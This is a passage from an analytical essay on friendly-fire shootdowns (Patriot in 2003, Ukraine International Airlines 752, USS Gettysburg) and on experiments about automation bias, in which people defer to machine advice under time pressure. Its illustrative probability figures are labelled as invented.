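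Some invented numbers illustrate what this disagreement depends on. Suppose the gun battle made an attacker and an airliner equally likely, and leave the transponder aside. If nine in ten airliners and every attacker would ignore the warnings, silence raises the chance of an attack only from 50% to about 53%. If one in ten attackers and 99 in 100 airliners would still be climbing at that range, the true altitude data cut the chance to about 10%, while a false report of a descent raises it to about 99%. Under these assumptions, the altitude report determines whether an attack is likely, and a captain who weighed the true altitude would have held fire.

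Crowe rejected the assumption about attackers, writing that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and 9 miles could still have come down and attacked the ship. Fogarty's report, which Crowe endorsed, describes altitude as one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent, though in reference to flights much higher than this one.

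## Patriot, 2003: crews that let a wrong classification stand

The crew of the Vincennes misidentified an airliner that the ship's computers had identified correctly. In the invasion of Iraq fifteen years later, the software of the US Army's Patriot missile system made the mistakes, and the crews did not correct them. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after a false report of a ballistic missile. The two shootdowns killed three airmen. Between them, an American F-16 attacked a Patriot battery.

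The Army classified its inquiry reports. The public evidence consists mainly of a summary of the British inquiry, press accounts of what US Central Command found, a short report by a Pentagon advisory panel, and the writings of John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who studied the classified reports.

### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted cabin where two soldiers sit at screens. In Echo Battery, which a Dallas television crew joined before the invasion, a lieutenant was in charge and an enlisted soldier selected tracks for identification, according to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004). A battalion command post, the Information and Coordination Central, directs several batteries over voice and data links.

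The software compares each track's flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria and displays a symbol as its warning, such as the one for a ballistic missile. The soldiers can check this classification by pressing a tab that shows the track's data, including whether it is flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Firing at the wrong object was a tolerable risk at that height in a nuclear war, but Patriot works lower down, among aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use the automatic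 mode.

That changed once Patriot began to engage ballistic missiles, which are too fast for people to handle step by step. Crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley heard several stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none ended in a shootdown, and the Army came home confident. It then used less experienced crews and trained them less.

In 2003 the Patriot batteries were in Iraq and Kuwait to stop ballistic missiles. They were not assigned to fight aircraft, but could fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence.

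### The Tornado

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 02:48 local time. The pilot had just begun his descent and was a little below 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile struck, killing him and his navigator. The Patriot battery's screen had shown a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards the battery crew. The battery crew queried the aircraft's IFF, received no answer and fired.

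The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, which found that the Patriot crew had complied with the rules for self-defence. The board listed eight contributory factors, several of which had deprived the crew of evidence that the aircraft was friendly.

Programmers had based the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile on the many types in use worldwide, which made the criteria so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also faulted the rules of engagement, which did nothing to stop a battery from firing on a friendly aircraft that the software had labelled a missile.

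The system already treated a missing IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the crew's IFF query was not an independent check on the software. When the crew queried the aircraft and got no reply, they learned only what the symbol already reflected.

The battery also lacked its own communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its battalion only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. It therefore did not have the wider picture of the airspace, which the board thought would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft. The poor link may also explain why nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. McCarthy (2013) concluded in an MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, that the battery relied on a single means of identification,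 the encrypted Mode 4, and that Mode 4 failed.

It failed because of a fault in the aircraft, most likely in the power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the flight, but the board found no firm evidence that ZG710 answered a single query during the mission. If the power had failed completely, Mode 1 would have failed too, and the missing codes would not have mattered for this aircraft.

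Some early reports blamed the dead airmen for not switching on their IFF, and Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) repeated a report that they had missed the zone cleared for returning aircraft. The board concluded that the navigator had not switched the IFF off, deliberately or by accident, and that the aircraft had followed the published speed and height procedures. Planners had written those procedures without allowing for the Patriot batteries' positions or their missiles' flight paths.

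Sources disagree on how long the crew had. The British board says about one minute, and that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but the difference matters because a crew with ten seconds can do little but accept or refuse, while a minute leaves time to wait for the track to change or call a neighbour. The board's figure is better supported because it comes from an inquiry into this one event that had the aircraft's data recorder and witnesses from both countries, whereas Hawley mentions his in passing while discussing ballistic missiles.

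Even with a minute, the crew had little to check the symbol against except the aircraft's next few seconds of flight, and the Army had trained them to engage early. They came closer to approving the system's classification than to weighing it. Central Command called the shootdown "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

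The Tornado's silence was also weak evidence. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many exercises. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of fighting. If 1 in 100 had a transponder that did not answer, and 1 in 100 of those at some point met the missile criteria, about four friendly aircraft would have appeared as anti-radiation missiles. If Iraq had also fired one real anti-radiation missile, the symbol would have been right one time in five. With criteria ten times narrower, it would have been right about seven times in ten. All of these figures except the number of sorties are hypothetical, but they show why the board cared about the criteria.

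### The F-16 and the pilots' trust

On 24 March, the day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the battery and damaged its radar. AP reported no American casualties.

The pilot assumed the radar was Iraqi, according to a press article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The Defense Science Board likewise says that the battery was believed to be an enemy one, although the timing suggests that he no longer trusted Patriot crews not to target him. If he did think the radar was Iraqi, his mistake resembled that of the Patriot crew. He was correctly warned that a radar had targeted him, and he took it to be hostile.

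Lieutenant Nathan White, the Navy pilot who died on 2 April, left better evidence of how pilots felt. He described the routes that kept aircraft from colliding over Iraq and added that they would also "steer you clear of the army's Patriot batteries". UPI (2003) reported that avoiding Patriot missiles was one of his main concerns.

The attack also shows that a Patriot battery could come under anti-radiation missile fire in this war, as the crew that shot down the Tornado had feared, though this missile came from an American aircraft.

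### The F/A-18: three posts and one false missile

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any Patriot fired. According to Hawley, batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, White and another F/A-18 pilot were near Karbala, returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. According to Central Command's summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command post, which designated it a missile track. Seconds later a battery closer to the front also detected a missile and judged that the missile was aimed at it. The reports reinforced one another, and all three posts became "increasingly confident" that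 they were seeing the same missile. The command post then ordered two missiles launched.

Hawley's version differs on two points. He writes that there was no ballistic missile and that electromagnetic interference between radars had produced a false track. The battalion's tactical director gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor, a new type that uses its own seeker to find its target in the last moments, looked for a ballistic missile and found White's aircraft.

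Riggs, relying on unnamed Army sources, also reports that an order to make the launchers ready led to an automatic launch. Central Command's summary may have treated that order as the decision to fire. After the Tornado, commanders had added a safeguard that required a human act. If Hawley is right, nobody decided to fire, because the officer who performed that act did not realise that it would launch a missile.

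The posts could not treat their agreement as independent confirmation, because one error could have misled them all. Both batteries used Patriot radars, and the command post was judging what they sent it. Riggs's sources say the symbol indicated several batteries were tracking the missile, so the crew saw the number of radars as a reason to believe it. If interference produced the track, those radars may have shared a fault.

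Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longtime critic of Patriot, suggests in MIT Technology Review that batteries placed close together picked up one another's radar signals. Their computers then created false targets and matched them to real aircraft nearby. This hypothesis would reconcile Central Command's account, in which the posts misidentified an aircraft, with Hawley's, in which the track was an illusion. It would also mean that adding a second battery could create the false missile it then appeared to confirm.

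Suppose a single missile symbol was ten times as likely to be false as real. If another radar would show the same false missile only one time in a hundred, agreement raises the chance of a real missile to about 91%. If it would show the same false missile half the time, because the same interference affects both radars, agreement raises the chance only to about 17%. Operators who have heard from two batteries cannot tell which case applies unless somebody has told them how the false tracks arise.

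Riggs says the crew could have pressed the tab for the track's speed, but the missiles left before anybody did. The speed could have helped if the track was a misread F/A-18, which should have shown an aircraft's speed, but a track made by interference might have shown any speed. An Army board later decided that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the missiles in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considered this hindsight, and Central Command's spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. According to Riggs, the battalion's data recorders were not working, so the dispute may never be settled.

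Another crew saw much the same symbol that night and did not fire. Riggs reports that Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, saw the second F/A-18 change on its screen from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile. The crew had an order to launch, but they were farther back and had more time, so the officers waited to examine the flight data. The next day Echo Battery's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire on its own, but its officers did not trust the system and held back. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. If accurate, they are the clearest examples of deliberation by Patriot crews in the war.

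### Two firings out of eleven

American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The 18% rate of firing on friendly aircraft alarmed Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, and he asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate. With so few engagements, though, one more or one fewer friendly shootdown would have changed the rate to 25% or 10%.

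It also measures only how often a crew that fired was firing at a friendly aircraft. The risk to a pilot on any one flight was far lower, at about 1 in 20,000 (two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties). The Defense Science Board counted about 60 Patriot units in the theatre, so friendly aircraft could have come under a Patriot's observation millions of times, and even a very rare failure could kill someone. The board put the ratio of friendly sorties to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to 1.

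The 18% also leaves out every false missile that a crew declined to shoot at. Riggs reports hundreds of false tracks. If there were 300, a figure chosen for illustration, and nine real missiles, a missile symbol was right only about 3% of the time. Yet nine of the 11 engagements, or 82%, were against real missiles. Most of the errors were caught before launch, partly because people doubted the symbol. Before the war, Riggs was in a command post when soldiers saw what seemed to be an incoming ballistic missile. An employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

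### Hawley's explanation

Hawley had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning the Army about the automatic mode but could not get anybody to act on it. After 2003 one of the Army's lead investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. He says that specialists like him can foresee the kinds of errors people will make with automation, but not when or how often.

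His explanation starts years before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but this was not incorporated into the crews' training. Developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, and nobody tested whether they could. The culture after the Gulf War emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Training consisted of rote drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced soldiers in the key posts. The Army's own board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

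This leads Hawley to his central claim that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. The soldiers may have the authority to stop a launch, but they do not know enough to tell when they should. Military policy requires "positive human control" of such weapons, but Hawley says nobody has clearly defined the term, and officials may accept "a warm body at the system's control station" as enough. He blames the crews least, because they did what the Army had taught them.

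The British board and the Defense Science Board support much of this. Both found that the Army had trained operators to trust the system, and the British board added that the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had practised recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. Their agreement makes Hawley's account somewhat more credible, though he was also defending a view he had held for more than a decade.

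The explanation fits the Tornado better than the F/A-18. Riggs describes a battalion that was already suspicious. An officer wrote daily reports about false missiles, and the commander demanded that Raytheon's representative explain them. They believed the missile symbol on 2 April because it did not look like the false ones they had learned to recognise, and other posts seemed to confirm it. Better training might have taught the tactical director what his order would do. But crews who doubted the system also needed a way to tell which missiles were false, and they could not practise this because Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks. A Patriot unit in Jordan had seen the same problem before the war, but an internal Army report found that nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

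Better training might well have saved the Tornado. A crew practised in spotting false alarms might have waited, and the British board thought the system would then probably have reclassified the aircraft. But with no transponder reply, missing codes and no data link, the crew had almost no way to check the classification except to wait.

### What changed afterwards

The Air Force, which controlled the airspace, made the quickest change. After the F/A-18's loss, it took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can get permission. No more missiles came, so the rule went untested. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions still applied.

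The Army revised its procedures to add oversight of each decision to fire. It taught trainees to question the system's classifications and included incidents like those of 2003 in their training. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that the system could be wrong.

Hawley did not think it was enough. Training had not become much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they mastered the job. In a 2006 test of new software meant to correct the faults of 2003, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often. As late as 2017, he reported that such errors recurred when a test departed from its script and showed operators something new.

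### The case for trusting the system

The Army had a strong record against ballistic missiles. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claimed nine interceptions out of nine and said that the system had undoubtedly saved many lives. The Defense Science Board judged eight interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful, and it confirmed that none of the nine missiles had harmed coalition forces.

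Hawley agrees that some attacks require a nearly automatic defence. If dozens of missiles arrive together, operators who check each one will be overwhelmed, and too little trust in the automation becomes as dangerous as too much.

Firing early can make sense even on poor evidence. Suppose a missile would kill 98 people in a crowded camp and a wrong launch would kill an aircraft's crew of two. Firing then saves lives on average whenever the chance of a real missile exceeds 2%, and in the invented example above, a bare symbol had a 3% chance of being right. Commanders feared chemical warheads, which could have raised the toll much further.

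But crews seldom have to choose between firing at once and never firing. A crew that can check the track's speed in a few seconds and still intercept the missile loses little by checking. Alpha Battery had time to do this, though Echo Battery, apparently the missile's target, may not have.

The argument is also much weaker for the Tornado. An anti-radiation missile threatens the battery rather than a crowded camp, and the one the F-16 fired damaged a radar. Losing a radar can expose the troops it protects, but that is a smaller and less certain harm than a warhead landing among them. The Defense Science Board thought the automatic mode suited the heavy missile attacks it was meant for but was a poor match for a war in which Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles and friendly aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. It expected later wars to be harder, with missiles and aircraft attacking together, but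 still recommended giving operators more control.

### How the Navy and the Army divided the work

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the wrong identification | A sailor misreading a transponder reply | The system's software |
| People in a position to object | The officers and sailors in the ship's combat information centre, a flagship and other ships | Two soldiers in a cabin and a battalion command post, which the battery that shot down the Tornado could reach only by relay |
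| How the launch came about | The captain turned a key | One Patriot crew fired at the Tornado under self-defence rules, and an order to ready the launchers set off the automatic launch at the F/A-18 |
| Contrary evidence within reach | Altitude, a civil transponder reply and a flight timetable | The Tornado's changing flight path, had the crew waited, and perhaps the F/A-18's speed |

The Navy had left identification to people, with a senior officer responsible for the result. This gave the crew of Vincennes several chances to find their mistake, and one officer did suggest that the aircraft was an airliner, but it also allowed a wrong identification to spread by word of mouth. The Army had left identification to software and given a very small crew the job of watching it. That left fewer people who could start a rumour, but also fewer who could question the software's classification.

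After 2003 the Army moved towards the Navy's arrangement. Its new Fire Coordination Center, part of the battalion command post, resembled the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser and would take over the decision to fire if it worked. Hawley saw this as an admission that two people in a van could no longer do the job. The 2006 test included the new centre, but the crews' training had gone so badly that the results provide little evidence of whether the idea works.

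Vincennes is a reason to doubt that a bigger control room is enough. Hawley puts more weight on how an organisation treats its experts. His examples of organisations that do dangerous work reliably include nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, both run by the Navy, though he does not mention Aegis cruisers. He excludes Patriot units, partly because routine Army assignments move people on too soon. He adds that several of the reliable organisations had to build separate cultures, which often put them at odds with their parent organisations.

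## Two shootdowns since 2020: Ukraine International Airlines 752 and a US Navy F/A-18

By 2020, armed forces had been able to study the loss of Iran Air 655 for more than thirty years and the Patriot shootdowns for almost seventeen. Those cases had shown that a missing transponder reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, and that doubts about a target help only if they reach the person who fires. Yet on 8 January 2020 an Iranian missile crew near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. In December 2024 USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as Vincennes, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit a second.

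### Flight 752

Five days before the shootdown, an American drone strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. At about two in the morning on 8 January, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq used by American forces, and expected the United States to strike back. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that protects Iran's system of government, had placed mobile missile launchers around Tehran, some of them close to the international airport, but the airspace over the city stayed open.

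The fullest outside account is Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), by a team of officials who compared Iran's reports with other evidence, some of it classified. Canada had lost 55 citizens and was seeking reparations, so it was not neutral. But the team found no reason to doubt the times Iran had published. This section gives those times in Tehran time.

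| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:52 | Air traffic control asks the military to clear the flight |
| 05:55 | The flight receives clearance to start its engines |
| 06:12 | The airliner takes off |
| 06:13:56 | A launcher's operator begins analysing the target and classifies it as a threat |
| 06:14:19 | He tries to report it to a coordination centre, but the message does not arrive |
| 06:14:39 | He fires a missile |
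| 06:14:56 | The cockpit recorder picks up the detonation |
| 06:15:09 | He fires a second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The airliner crashes |

General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said that the operator had ten seconds to decide. By Iran's own timeline, the operator fired 43 seconds after he started analysing the target and 20 seconds after he tried to call. The first missile took 17 seconds to reach the airliner. Experts told the Canadian team that an operator could probably stop a missile in flight by cutting off its radar guidance. The operator fired the second missile 13 seconds after the first reached the airliner, having seen that the first had not destroyed the target.

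### A display turned by 105 degrees

The launcher was a Russian-made Tor-M1, a vehicle that carries its own radars and short-range missiles. Its radar finds a target's direction relative to the vehicle, so the system needs the vehicle's heading to show where the target is coming from. According to Iran's investigators, the crew moved the Tor 100 metres at 04:54 and left it misaligned by 105 degrees. Binnie's *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner* reported that Iran had first given the figure as 107 degrees. Either error would have made an airliner coming from the airport, to the south-east, appear to come from the south-west, the direction of Iraq.

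Some invented numbers show how much the false direction mattered. Suppose an unknown target was equally likely to be a cruise missile or an airliner. If nine in ten missiles but one in 100 airliners would come from the direction of Iraq, the false direction raises the chance of a missile to about 99%. If one in 100 missiles but nine in ten airliners would come from the direction of the airport, the true direction lowers the chance of a missile to about 1%.

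The false direction came from a human mistake in setting up the equipment. As far as the published evidence shows, the operator then classified the target himself. Experts consulted by the Canadians said the main screen of such a system usually shows an unidentified object only as an icon. They also said a Tor cannot easily tell airliners from cruise missiles on its own, though a competent operator using one properly should be able to.

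The operator had other evidence. The misalignment should not have affected the displayed speed or altitude, and the airliner was climbing, which would be odd for a missile about to strike. If 1 in 100 missiles and 99 in 100 airliners would be climbing, taking the climb into account would have brought the probability of a missile back down from 99% to about 48%. That is still alarming, but it is a strong reason to ask somebody else. The Canadian team did not know how clearly this Tor showed changes in altitude, so the operator may not have been able to use this evidence.

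His other means of checking were poor. The team could not establish whether this Tor had working IFF. Russian IFF sets may be unable to query civil transponders because the two use different radio bands. A Tor can also carry a television camera, which might have shown the airliner's flashing lights in the dark, but nobody has said whether the operator used one.

### The call that did not get through

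Iran's military had cleared flight 752 to start its engines. Requiring this clearance was the only protection Iran had put in place for flights leaving Tehran, and its military had rated the risk of misidentifying one as low. By Iran's account, a joint civil and military centre also had the flight's details and civilian radar data. Someone therefore knew what the aircraft was, but Iran has not said whether anyone told the missile crews.

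WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020) says the operator messaged his command and got no answer. According to Iran's final report of March 2021, the coordination centre's recordings contain no such message, which makes it less likely that anyone ignored him. The Canadians could not confirm that he had tried to send one.

OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for people in flight operations, quotes an earlier Iranian report stating that an operator who cannot reach the centre and has no order to fire is "not authorised to fire". This rule is stricter than the Patriot crews' self-defence rule of 2003. But the launcher had no equivalent of the Soviet preliminary command to enforce it, so the operator could fire without an order by pressing a button.

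If the operator did make the call, he was looking for a second opinion, which is some evidence of deliberation, and a reply might well have changed his mind. He then fired without one, under the strain of a crew that expected to be among an attacker's first targets. Hajizadeh suggested that jamming or an overloaded network had cut the link. The Canadians found no evidence of jamming and thought overload more likely because every unit was on alert, which is also when backup communications would have been most useful.

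### Disputes over Iran's account

Iran denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft, and workers bulldozed the crash site before foreign investigators could examine it. Canada's Transportation Safety Board told Iran within hours that it would appoint an expert to the inquiry, according to *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (Fox and Van Themsche, 2021). The board later objected when Iran's investigators excluded the military's decisions from their work. The investigators' final report therefore focuses on one operator and does not describe his training, his crewmates or his commanders.

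The most important factual dispute is about when the Tor was operating. Iran says it was on standby from the move at 04:54 until 06:07, five minutes before flight 752 took off. The Canadian team found this hard to believe because the unit was on the highest alert. They also doubted that a 100-metre move would require a new alignment, and thought the Tor had probably been operating for six hours.

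Four other airliners left the airport between 05:00 and 05:39 on similar paths. If the Tor was already misaligned and its radar was on, they too would have seemed to come from Iraq, and the operator should have asked his command about them. The Canadians conclude that the command very likely missed several chances to notice the fault.

If the operator saw four airliners apparently approaching from Iraq, something kept him from firing at them. The most natural explanation is that he reached his command and it identified them, but that would mean his superiors corrected the same mistake several times without asking why it kept happening. Iran's version explains the four safe departures more simply, but Iran has published nothing to support it.

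Hajizadeh added that the air defence network had reported incoming cruise missiles several times that night and told units to be vigilant. The United States did not strike back, so those reports were false as well, and they must have made the operator readier to believe in an attack. The Canadians think Iran was tracking several objects without being able to tell airliners from threats. American regulators barred US airlines from Tehran's airspace at 03:40, citing possible "miscalculation or misidentification", but Ukraine was not on the distribution list for the notice.

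In May 2021 an Ontario court ruled, in a suit by victims' relatives, that the launch had been intentional and an act of terrorism. Iran did not defend the case, so the judge heard only one side. A month later the Canadian team reported finding no evidence that anyone had planned or ordered the shootdown. Misidentification is the better-supported explanation, though Iran holds most of the evidence that could prove it.

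### USS Gettysburg

The Gettysburg's task was to coordinate air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. On 21 December 2024 the carrier launched its first strikes on the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships in the Red Sea. The Houthis responded sooner than the Americans expected, and the ships spent several hours engaging drones and anti-ship cruise missiles, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*.

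Early the next morning, local time, two F/A-18s were returning to the carrier when the Gettysburg fired a missile at each. The first crew saw the missile turn towards them and ejected, and both crew members survived. The second crew considered ejecting but lit their afterburners and kept flying. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), a newspaper account of the Navy's investigation.

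The Navy released the investigation in December 2025 with many of its conclusions blacked out. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes its account of the equipment problems at length. The ship's IFF had failed intermittently in several ways, sometimes showing old data and sometimes not displaying replies in Mode 5, an encrypted military mode. Link 16, the data network on which aircraft and ships share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. The Gettysburg had also reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead also had radar trouble.

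The crew believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared as "unknown", and the ship then treated them as cruise missiles. The published findings do not make clear whether a sailor or the software identified them as missiles. Either way, the equipment first failed to mark friendly aircraft as friendly, and the people reading the display gave the missing mark too much weight.

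They did so partly because the sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was failing. Suppose a track is equally likely to be a missile or a friendly jet before anyone considers IFF. If IFF marks 99 in 100 friendly jets, the absence of a mark raises the chance of a missile to about 99%. If it marks only half of them, the chance is about 67%. If it marks none, the chance stays at 50%, but a sailor who thinks the system works will still be nearly certain that the track is a missile.

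Unlike the Tornado's IFF fault in 2003, the Gettysburg's fault was on the ship that fired. Sailors had seen it repeatedly, but it was not properly reported up the chain of command. Navy officers told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships and that the service had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. More than 30 American warships had fought in the region, so a software fault alone does not explain why this crew fired on its own aircraft.

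### A crew that hardly knew its own strike group

The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It had rejoined the group three days earlier and had not helped plan the strikes, even though it was responsible for air defence. One officer complained that the ships' joint training had lasted two days and left no time to fix what did not work. On the night of the shootdown, some units had not received the air defence plan, and a late change assigned strike aircraft to hunt drones. The change surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors about it.

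The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists poor integrated training, a lack of cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up when a shipmate, including a superior, is making a mistake. The crew may well have been tired after hours of fighting, but the summary does not list fatigue as a cause of the shootdown, though it mentions the strain of combat operations in connection with an arresting-wire failure five months later.

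### Who knew better

The carrier was the obvious ship to ask, since the jets were about to land on it, but by TWZ's account it and the cruiser were giving aircrews conflicting information. The strike group's staff first noticed trouble when their lawyer saw "blue tracks", the symbols for friendly aircraft, where the display had shown a cruise missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

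Both came in the same minute as the first missile, probably too late to help its target. They might have stopped the second missile, which followed about a minute later. But the strike group's battle watch captain, the officer running its command post, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports cease-fire calls that people ignored or did not hear. The two accounts are compatible if someone other than the watch captain made the calls.

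According to The Maritime Executive's *USN Reports on Incidents During Truman's Deployment Citing Human Errors*, the investigators found that people throughout the chain of command had failed to recognise or voice concerns and had relied too much on technology instead of judgment. The Gettysburg's crew needed to distrust their computer, unlike the crew of the Vincennes, who should have believed theirs.

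The investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given the information he had, and that action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy relieved him of command about a month after the shootdown. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he too had failed, by not assessing how much risk had built up in the strike group.

According to the investigators, evidence against firing was available to the captain, but the published findings do not establish whether it would have changed his mind. The third jet might offer a clue. If someone on the Gettysburg stopped that engagement because they doubted the display, their reasons would be more useful to other crews than another list of failures.

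### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Three American F-15Es were lost over Kuwait in March 2026. Early reports attributed the losses to ground-based air defences, but later ones attributed them to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot, whose mistake would not have involved Patriot's software or crews. Unless an inquiry finds that a Patriot battery fired, the case is not evidence about how people respond to that system.

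## Experiments on automated advice under time pressure

Investigators of a shootdown have to guess what the crew would have done with a better display or a working IFF, but experimenters can give many people the same decision, give some of them a machine's advice, make that advice wrong on purpose and count how many follow it. Psychologists started doing this with simulated cockpits in the 1990s, and others have since used pictures of aircraft, drone targets, faces and mammograms.

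### Cockpit experiments in the 1990s

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested 80 student volunteers on a simulated flight. Half had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The students who had only their instruments did better. Aviation Today (2000), a trade publication, reported that the response rate of the group with the computer did not come "even close" to theirs.

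Skitka compared the same events with and without an aid and found that people with the aid missed more of the events it failed to flag, but did modestly better on all the others. Whether such an aid is worth having therefore depends on how often it fails. Suppose, to invent some figures, that it raises the share of events people catch from 90% to 95% when it works, and cuts the share to 60% when it misses something. People would then catch more events with the aid than without it as long as it missed fewer than one event in seven.

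Professional pilots also acted on a false computer warning in a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. The pilots flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, whose instruments are computer screens. When a message falsely reported an engine fire, virtually all of them shut the engine down, according to Aviation Today. Some later remembered other signs of trouble that had not been there.

Shutting down the engine may have been reasonable, since an airliner can fly without one engine but a fire could destroy the plane. If ignoring a real fire is 20 times as bad as shutting down a working engine, a pilot should shut the engine down whenever the chance of a fire is above about 5%. The false memories are more troubling, because a pilot who remembers a confirmation that never came will pass it on to others as evidence. Many of the Vincennes crew remembered a dive that the ship's tapes did not show.

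### Aircraft and drone targets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

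People changed their answers after 23% of the recommendations. This is less alarming because they were barely better than chance at the task, and someone who is guessing does no worse by following advice that is right half the time. In five practice rounds, with no time limit and with feedback after each answer, they got an average of 2.65 aircraft right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing.

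*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) simulated higher stakes. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and they answered again before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile. The experimenters reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot introduced itself as fallible, and it agreed or disagreed at random.

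When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and 67% of the time in an online one with 423. Their accuracy in these cases fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. Making the robot more humanlike had little effect, and people reversed 65% of the time even with a version that gave its verdict in a text box.

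Whether they were wrong to reverse depends on what they could have known about the robot. Suppose you are right 72% of the time and an adviser whose errors are independent of yours disagrees with you. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, the chance that your answer is right falls to about 22%, and changing it is the better choice. If the adviser is guessing, the chance stays at 72%. Holbrook's participants never learned whether any answer was correct, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing. In the online experiment, they rated it as better at the task than themselves.

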